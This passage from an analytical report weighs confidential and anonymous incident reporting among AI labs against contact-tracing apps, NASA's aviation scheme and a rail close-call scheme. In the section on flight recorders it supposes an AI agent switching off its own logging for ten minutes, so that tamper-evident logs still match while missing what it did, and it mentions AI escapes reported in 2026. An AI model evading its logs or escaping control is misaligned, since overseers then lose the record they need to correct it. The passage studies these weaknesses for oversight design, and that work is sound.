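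Wei and Heim find that reporters tend to trust a recipient more if it has no power to punish them. But such a recipient can't fine a lab for lying. It could refuse to circulate the lab's reports or expel the lab, though expulsion would also cut off any true warnings the lab might have sent later.

Ding offers a theoretical argument for keeping reports confidential even when all of them are true. In the model, a lab finds proof that its system has a dangerous ability. A public warning helps others defend themselves, but a rival may take it as a sign that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. Advanced labs have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches some defenders but not the rival. In a numerical example, the results change as follows.

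| | Public warnings only | Confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a dangerous finding | 18% | 31% |
| Less advanced labs that report one | 28% | 33% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 8% |

The less advanced labs still report only in public. About a third of the advanced labs that report use the confidential channel, which is enough to change how the rival responds to public warnings.

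The percentages come from values Ding chose for illustration, not from data on real labs. The model also assumes that a lab can warn only if it has verifiable evidence, so no lab in the model can lie. Its confidential channel works because the rival hears nothing, but when labs warn one another, the rivals are the recipients. Removing the sender's name would hide which lab had made the advance but would still reveal that one of them had. Ding's result therefore supports confidential warnings to software makers more than warnings to competitors.

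### Flight recorders and investigators

The Linux Foundation quotes the SAFE draft's principle that "trust is not a security control". Members would have to keep evidence that includes the identities and permissions an agent used. Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that the harness, the software through which an agent uses its tools, is like an aircraft's flight recorder because it can see everything the agent does.

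The comparison with a flight recorder has a weakness, because a lab runs the harness and stores the logs itself, so it could rewrite them more easily than pilots could rewrite a recorder. Pustozerova and colleagues want incident records to resist tampering or at least reveal it, but they consider storing so much data efficiently in that form an open problem.

Even a tamper-evident log may be incomplete. If a lab gave an outsider a hash of its logs every evening, the outsider could later check whether the logs had been changed since then, but not whether they were complete to begin with. If an agent had switched off its own logging for ten minutes that day, the logs would still match the hash but would not record what the agent did in that time.

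A separate record kept by someone else is better evidence. Hugging Face, for example, could compare OpenAI's account of the July attack with its own traces. But a near miss inside a lab may leave no trace anywhere else, so outsiders depend entirely on what the lab kept. Wei and Heim add that companies sometimes deliberately keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits, which is a good reason to specify in advance what labs must preserve.

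An independent investigator could read the full logs in confidence and tell the other labs only that the incident was real and what they should check. The labs would then rely on the investigator's word instead of a competitor's. GovAI, which wants such investigations for serious cases, notes that the EU's rules don't require them.

Wei and Heim describe the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, as a model. The board lets outside parties take part in its investigations, and they are more willing to cooperate because they gain access to information about the incident. AI labs might find that arrangement less attractive if the outside parties were their competitors.

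AI investigators would also have less established practice to draw on, since Wei and Heim find that the field has no agreed methods for investigating incidents. The work is slow, too. METR's investigation at Anthropic was initially planned to last eight weeks. That much time might be acceptable for investigating an attack on another company, but not for every near miss. An urgent warning would have to go out before anyone had verified it.

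### Proving membership without a name

Cryptography can at least keep outsiders from sending reports. In *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya define a credential system as one where users obtain credentials from organisations and then show that they have them. The system is anonymous if nobody can link the same user's transactions.

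*Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (Slamanig, 2025) explains the idea with an issuer, a user and a verifier. Suppose the Frontier Model Forum is the issuer and gives each of the six companies in its pilot a credential, which is in effect the Forum's digital signature on a list of facts such as "member" and the company's name. When a company sends a report, it proves that it holds a valid signature on the word "member" without revealing its name. The other labs, as verifiers, learn that one of the six sent the report.

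The credential has to be unforgeable, so that a company can't prove membership it was never given. It also has to be unlinkable, which in the strongest version means it stays unlinkable even if the Forum and all the recipients pool their records. Slamanig stresses that unlinkability doesn't guarantee much anonymity, because it can hold with only two possible users, and a guess would then be right half the time. The company would also need to hide its internet address by other means.

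A credential would stop pranksters and outside hackers from flooding the channel with warnings, but a dishonest rival would hold one too, as a member. The credential proves only that the sender is allowed to report. A lab could attach a valid proof to an incident it had made up, much as a patient could use a genuine code to upload someone else's keys.

If reports couldn't be linked to each other, a lab that lied repeatedly would be protected, because the others couldn't tell that a false alarm in March and a warning in June came from the same sender. If each lab used a fixed pseudonym, the others could judge it by its record, but they could also combine the details of all its reports and would probably soon identify it. The system would also need to limit how many reports each lab could send, for instance with one-time credentials. Otherwise, a single lab could still file the four false reports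 needed to expose a rival.

The design by Camenisch and Lysyanskaya includes an option to revoke anonymity, which might deter liars. But labs would have to trust whoever held the power to reveal a sender's name, much as they would trust a confidential recipient. Before using that power against a liar, that party would also have to establish that the report was false, which would require evidence an anonymous sender has little reason to provide.

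## How many take part when reporting is voluntary?

Exposure notification depends on both people in an encounter volunteering to take part. If Alice and Bob share a train carriage, the app can warn Bob only if both were running it at the time and Alice later agrees to report her positive test.

Low uptake therefore does more damage than one might expect. Suppose that 20% of people use an app, and that users are no more likely than anyone else to meet one another. The chance that both people in an encounter use it is

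```
0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
```

so the app covers about 4% of encounters. Twice as many users would cover four times as many encounters, and it would take 71% of the population to cover half of them.

Switzerland was close to this example. *Using Venn Diagrams to Evaluate Digital Contact Tracing* gives an estimate of 1.7 million active users in a population of 8.4 million, or 20%. Squaring that share gives a coverage of about 4%. People had downloaded the app almost 3 million times, and using downloads instead of active users would give a coverage of nearly 13%, about three times too high.

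In practice, users cluster. What matters is how many of a user's own contacts also have the app:

```
coverage = share of people who use the app × share of their contacts who use it
```

If half of a country's people live in cities and half in villages, and 40% of city dwellers but no villagers use the app, overall uptake is 20%. If the two groups never meet, 40% of each user's contacts also have the app, so it covers 8% of encounters, compared with 4% if the same number of users were spread evenly across the country. Clustering also leaves gaps, in this case all the villages. The NHS COVID-19 app, used in England and Wales, was only for people aged 16 or over, so it covered no encounters between schoolchildren under 16.

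### What the NHS app achieved

Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues published the main evaluation of the NHS app in *Nature* in 2021. It covers the app's launch on 24 September 2020 through the end of that year. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues later studied the app's whole first year in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (2023). They estimated that the app had about 13.5 million active users in December 2020, or 23% of the population.

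Many of those users could not send or receive alerts. Over the year, between 71% and 88% of them had Bluetooth tracing switched on, and an estimated 40% to 55% of users who tested positive agreed to warn their contacts. With an even spread of users, the share of encounters with an infected person that could have led to an alert is

```
lowest:   (0.23 × 0.71)² × 0.40 ≈ 1%
highest:  (0.23 × 0.88)² × 0.55 ≈ 2%
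```

The estimates of the app's effect are much larger than this suggests. Wymant and colleagues estimated it in two ways. They modelled it from the number of alerts the app sent each day, and they compared similar neighbouring local authorities with different levels of uptake.

| Method | Cases averted, October to December 2020 | Range | Fall in cases for each extra percentage point of users |
|---|---|---|---|
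| Model based on alerts | 284,000 | 108,000 to 450,000 | 0.8% |
| Comparison of neighbouring areas | 594,000 | 317,000 to 914,000 | 2.3% |

England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases in those months. Without the app, there would have been about 2.2 million by the model's estimate, so the app prevented 13% of them. The comparison of areas gives an estimate of 24%. Early publicity used the larger estimate, with Computer Weekly's *NHS Covid-19 app alerts 1.7 million contacts* reporting that the app had prevented 600,000 cases. SPS's *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, an NHS commentary, describes the model as the more conservative of the two methods.

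The comparison doesn't isolate the app's effect, because people who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways, and their neighbourhoods might have had fewer cases even without the app. Kendall (2021), in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*, writes that it was hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the app, and that its privacy protections left the researchers with very little data.

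On 29 October 2020, the developers updated the app's settings, and it began to send 2.9 times as many alerts for each reported case. The estimated benefit rose by a factor of between 2.4 and 2.8. A model that counts alerts would show this rise automatically, so the update mainly tests the comparison between areas. If that comparison had only reflected how careful people were in different areas, there would be little reason for the estimated effect to more than double after a software update.

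But how could an app that covered 1% or 2% of encounters prevent 13% of cases? Part of the answer is that prevention compounds. If an app stops 1% of infections in every round of transmission, then after 15 rounds, or about 75 days, the number of new infections is

```
0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86
```

of what it would have been, a fall of 14%. The fall over the whole period would be smaller, since the early rounds hardly change. Clustering may account for some of the rest. Kendall and colleagues found that uptake varied considerably from area to area, and they list clustering among the reasons why the app worked better in some places than in others.

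For the full year, they estimate that the app prevented about a million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). There was little data on how many people followed the app's advice, so these figures depend on assumptions about it. Some of the researchers also worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over the app. Still, the alerts reached people more likely to be infected. Users who had recently had one were always more likely than other users to report a positive test, with odds 2.4 times as high at the lowest point and 77 times as high in May 2021.

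### Why people joined and left

In spring 2021, some public venues in England began to require visitors to leave contact details, which they could do conveniently by scanning a code with the app. The number of active users rose to 18 million by early July. Some of them did not want contact tracing, and the number of phones with it switched on peaked at 13.9 million.

That summer the app sent so many alerts that the press called it a "pingdemic". By late September, active users had fallen to 14.6 million and phones with tracing switched on to 10.6 million. Kendall and colleagues think the alerts and the bad publicity may have caused the fall. The app was equally anonymous throughout, but people seem to have joined when it was useful to them and left when they kept getting alerts to stay at home.

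The consent figure gives even more reason to doubt that anonymity will bring in reports. About half of the people who had installed the app, tested positive and entered the result declined to warn their contacts, even though the app would not have given those contacts their names. Some may have phoned their friends instead, or shared a home with everyone they had met. Those who declined could still receive other people's warnings.

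In Switzerland, people who got an alert had a reason to ignore it, because they would get no compensation for pay lost by staying at home. *Using Venn Diagrams to Evaluate Digital Contact Tracing* reports that they could have a free test and were told to call a hotline, which found quarantine necessary in about 20% of cases but could only recommend it. The app still seems to have helped. Ballouz, Menges and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence and Association of Digital Proximity Tracing App Notifications*, surveyed infected people and their contacts in Zurich and linked alerts to earlier quarantine. As with the NHS app, some of that link may be due to the kind of person who installs a contact tracing app.

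Around 1.9 million people, or 26.1% of residents aged 16 and over, had used Switzerland's app by the time the country switched it off in April 2022, according to *Interplay of Digital Proximity App Use and SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine Uptake in Switzerland*.

The DP-3T team, which helped launch apps in five countries including Switzerland, concluded that no technical improvement can make up for low participation. Some obstacles to participation were practical. Owners of older iPhones had to wait six months for a version that worked, and many had lost interest by then. Delays in issuing upload codes also made the apps look useless.

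The team was surprised that worries about privacy kept people away, even though the designers had worked hard to protect privacy. Only experts understood the protections. Most users could not check them, and the public dispute between supporters of centralised and decentralised designs may have confused people further.

Privacy also made it hard to show that the apps worked. They collected almost no data, so nobody could quickly calculate how many infections they had prevented. Researchers did find evidence by other means, but it mostly didn't reach people outside research. The team now recommends building in privacy-preserving statistics from the start, though it admits that this is difficult.

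### Pilots and railway workers

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual example of a voluntary scheme that worked. Wei and Heim report that it has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s. They attribute its success to several decisions. NASA has no power to punish anyone and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions, and it involved the industry early in the design.

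In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting his own mistake to NASA. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to remain clear of a restricted area above California, so he thought he was cleared to enter and flew through its corner. NASA protected his identity, and because he filed promptly he got limited immunity for the violation. Other pilots could learn from the mix-up because NASA publishes a database of reports and regular bulletins.

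The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates American railroads, started a similar scheme in 2007 and also asked NASA to run it. Fifteen years later, 23 of the country's nearly 800 railroads were taking part, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

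The 23 railroads that had joined the scheme were only about 3% of all railroads, but they employed about 23% of eligible workers. None of the seven largest freight railroads, which earn 95% of the industry's freight revenue, had joined.

The rail scheme resembles the aviation one in most respects. A driver who misses a temporary speed limit, for example, typically has three working days to send NASA a report. NASA checks it, phones the driver if something is unclear, removes the names and destroys the original. After at least 30 days, it sends the anonymised version to a review team of managers, union representatives and FRA inspectors, who look for the cause and propose a remedy. If the report meets the conditions, the railroad may not discipline the driver, and the FRA will not penalise the driver or the railroad.

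GAO asked 14 railroads outside the scheme why they had not joined. Ten, including all seven of the largest, said they had their own reporting systems. Six objected to the limits on discipline, and three of those six feared that workers would report incidents just to escape punishment. Five said the information took too long to arrive, and five doubted that it would stay confidential. GAO did not choose the 14 as a representative sample, so the proportions may differ across the industry.

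The railroads prefer their own systems, but the FRA pointed out that one railroad doesn't see what another's system collects. Fortune (2024) also reported that, according to the unions, workers hesitate to use company hotlines because they fear retribution.

The main difference between the two schemes seems to be who has to agree. Accascina flew his own plane, could decide by himself to file a report, and received the immunity himself. A railway worker can't use the federal scheme unless the railroad has signed an agreement with the FRA and any unions. By signing, the railroad gives up some of its power over its staff in return for some protection from the regulator, but most railroads evidently did not think that was enough.

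| | Aviation | Rail | SAFE draft for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree before anyone can report | The pilot | The railroad, the FRA and any unions | The company |
| Who receives the report | NASA | NASA | The exchange |
| What the reporter gains | Limited immunity from the regulator | Protection from the employer and the regulator | No formal legal protection |
| Who gives up power to punish | The regulator | The employer and the regulator | Nobody |
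| Take-up | Over 2 million reports | 23 of nearly 800 railroads in 2022 | Still a draft in September 2026 |

The protection can have limits. The railroads' trade group told reporters that the aviation industry can discipline a worker who reports the same violation twice within five years. According to Fortune, the railroads wanted a similar rule.

Public pressure was not enough to bring the largest U.S. freight railroads fully into the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). After a freight train derailed in Ohio in early 2023 and released toxic gas, they all promised to join, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Two and a half years after the accident, CBS News found that none had fully done so. BNSF and Norfolk Southern had begun partial trials, and a federal working group set up to negotiate the railroads' entry had disbanded. The Federal Railroad Administration's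 *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (July 2026) examined one such trial, but it was meant to improve how the railroad ran the scheme, not to measure whether the scheme prevented accidents.

CBS News mentions studies in which the railroad reporting scheme reduced accidents by about 20%. Railroads that volunteer may already take safety more seriously, so the effect at other railroads could be smaller. One large freight railroad that tried the scheme in its early years told GAO that its close calls did not seem to be decreasing.

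### Too few to hide, too few to learn from

The rail scheme's trouble with small companies is probably the most useful part of its history for AI labs. One small freight railroad told GAO that it had so few employees and incidents that it would struggle to keep a reporter's identity confidential. Another small railroad and a passenger railroad both joined in 2019. When GAO asked about three years later, the small railroad had received one report and the passenger railroad five, too few to identify a trend.

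Hiding a sender would be just as hard in a scheme for six labs, even though the labs are very large and each might have many near misses.

Many of the railway reports also lacked detail. One read only "I was speeding". NASA needed to phone back about 73% of reporters and succeeded in 60% of those cases, so roughly 29% of all reports went to the review teams without the missing details. Workers often didn't answer calls from unknown numbers, and some worried about confidentiality. NASA could at least try to call because it knew who the reporters were, which the recipient of an anonymous report would not know.

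The effect of a lab staying out depends on the system's design. If one of six labs stays out, a system that only compares records between members goes from 15 pairs of labs to ten, losing a third of the possible matches. If each lab instead sends warnings to everyone, the system loses about a sixth of the warnings, assuming the labs have similar numbers of incidents. Low participation therefore affects warnings less than matching, but a lab that receives warnings has less need to send any.

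### Listening without contributing

A member who takes information from a group without sharing any is *free riding*. Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence*, discuss how this happens among organisations that exchange warnings about cyberattacks. A member may keep quiet while still reading what others send because it fears that a weakness it admits to will leak to the public or an attacker.

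Suppose six labs each have one incident. A lab that reports its incident loses 3 points through legal risk, staff time and embarrassment, and every other lab gains 1 point from the report, so each lab is tempted not to report.

```
All six report:             5 − 3 = 2 points each
Five report, one listens:   the listener gets 5, the others get 4 − 3 = 1
Nobody reports:             0 points each
```

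All six labs are better off if everyone reports than if nobody does. But each lab gains 3 points by not reporting its own incident, whatever the others do.

If labs had to decide only once whether to report, the sensible choice would be to stay silent. But labs deal with one another for years, so five of them could refuse to share with a sixth that never contributes, provided they knew which lab it was. If an anonymous channel carries 12 reports in a year, its members can't tell whether six labs sent two each or one lab sent all 12. A trusted recipient who knew the senders could at least count how many reports each lab sent.

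Mohaisen and colleagues point out that earlier theoretical work measured how much members took part but not the quality of what they shared, so a member who sent out-of-date information would count as a contributor. A lab could do much the same by regularly reporting trivial near misses.

The example leaves out competition, which gives labs another reason not to report. In Ding's model, described earlier, a rival can infer from a warning about a dangerous ability that the sender is ahead. Even with a confidential channel that bypasses the rival, more than two thirds of the advanced labs in Ding's numerical example do not report.

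The Frontier Model Forum warns that members soon stop sharing useful information if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. It therefore keeps its agreement narrow and aims to give the teams working on a particular risk information they can use, so that taking part remains worth their time. It calls the first year's results "promising" and says the shared information also helped it develop practical resources against misuse.

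The Forum has not published how many reports each member sent, or whether some members only received them. A company thinking of joining has to trust the Forum's claim that the exchange is worthwhile. The DP-3T team had a similar problem, and so did the FRA. GAO criticised the FRA for not telling the wider industry about safety trends and successful fixes from the rail scheme, and argued that doing so could attract new members. FRA officials agreed that sharing this information would be useful, but had not done so because of limited staff and concerns about confidentiality. GAO has since marked its recommendation on sharing trends as implemented.

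### What a safe harbour can offer

Wei and Heim find that legal uncertainty and fear of liability are among the most common reasons individuals and companies give for not reporting. A safe harbour, a promise not to use a report against whoever made it, would address that fear. GovAI wants governments to test the idea, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that regulation could protect developers from liability that arises from taking part.

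A safe harbour gives pilots a reason to report a mistake, because an air traffic controller may have seen it anyway. Suppose a lab expects to lose $10 million in fines and lawsuits if the public learns of an incident. The value of a safe harbour to that lab depends on whether the incident would otherwise come out.

```
Half of such incidents come out:       0.5 × $10 million = $5 million
One in a hundred comes out:           0.01 × $10 million = $100,000
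```

Immunity is worth $5 million to the lab in the first row but only $100,000 to the lab in the second, which may be less than the investigation costs. A safe harbour would still remove the extra legal risk that a report creates, but it would give a lab little reason to report a near miss that no outsider could have seen.

In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores argues that controllers and military radar operators can see aircraft without anyone filing a report, whereas a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no comparable leverage. He also doubts that lawmakers would offer the companies immunity after the escapes that came to light in the summer of 2026. Accascina calls this a good point and replies that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record.

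SAFE has no safe harbour. According to Axios, the alliance behind it is relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing, and Julien Soriano of NVIDIA said there had been "very little pushback". But NVIDIA helped write the draft, and agreeing with a draft doesn't commit a company to anything. Even when the freight railroads publicly promised to join their scheme, few took part. Among the leading labs, Amazon had joined the alliance by early August, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not.

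Accascina has a different complaint, that SAFE copies NASA's scheme but has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the result. He would keep the reports confidential and publish the lessons by default, with narrow, temporary exceptions. The company whose system failed could correct errors but would not be the only judge of what was safe to publish.

Another option, proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, is for developers to pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. This would give a lab a reason to contribute even when nobody else knows about its incident. However, someone would have to decide what counts as good faith, which is hard without knowing which reports came from which lab.

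### Does anonymity bring in more reports?

None of these schemes tested anonymity by itself. NASA offers pilots confidentiality, immunity and useful bulletins together, so we can't tell from its two million reports which of the three matters most.

The rail scheme is a partial comparison with the aviation scheme. NASA receives the reports in both, and confidentiality is much the same, but take-up is far lower in rail. This suggests that confidentiality is not enough when a company has to agree first and sees little benefit, but it doesn't show that confidentiality is unimportant. Some workers distrusted the rail scheme even though officials said they knew of no breach, and they would presumably have trusted it even less if NASA had passed on their names.

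The evidence that legal protection encourages reporting is somewhat more direct for individuals. Most physicians in the survey mentioned earlier said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain their reports. But people who say they would report don't always do it, and Wei and Heim note that some fear exposure even under anonymous systems.

Participation by companies is harder to judge because few schemes have asked them to report their own failures to competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic described several incidents in 2026 under their own names and without a safe harbour, so not every disclosure requires anonymity. Outsiders had already felt the effects of most of these incidents, but OpenAI also disclosed two that no outsider could have seen.
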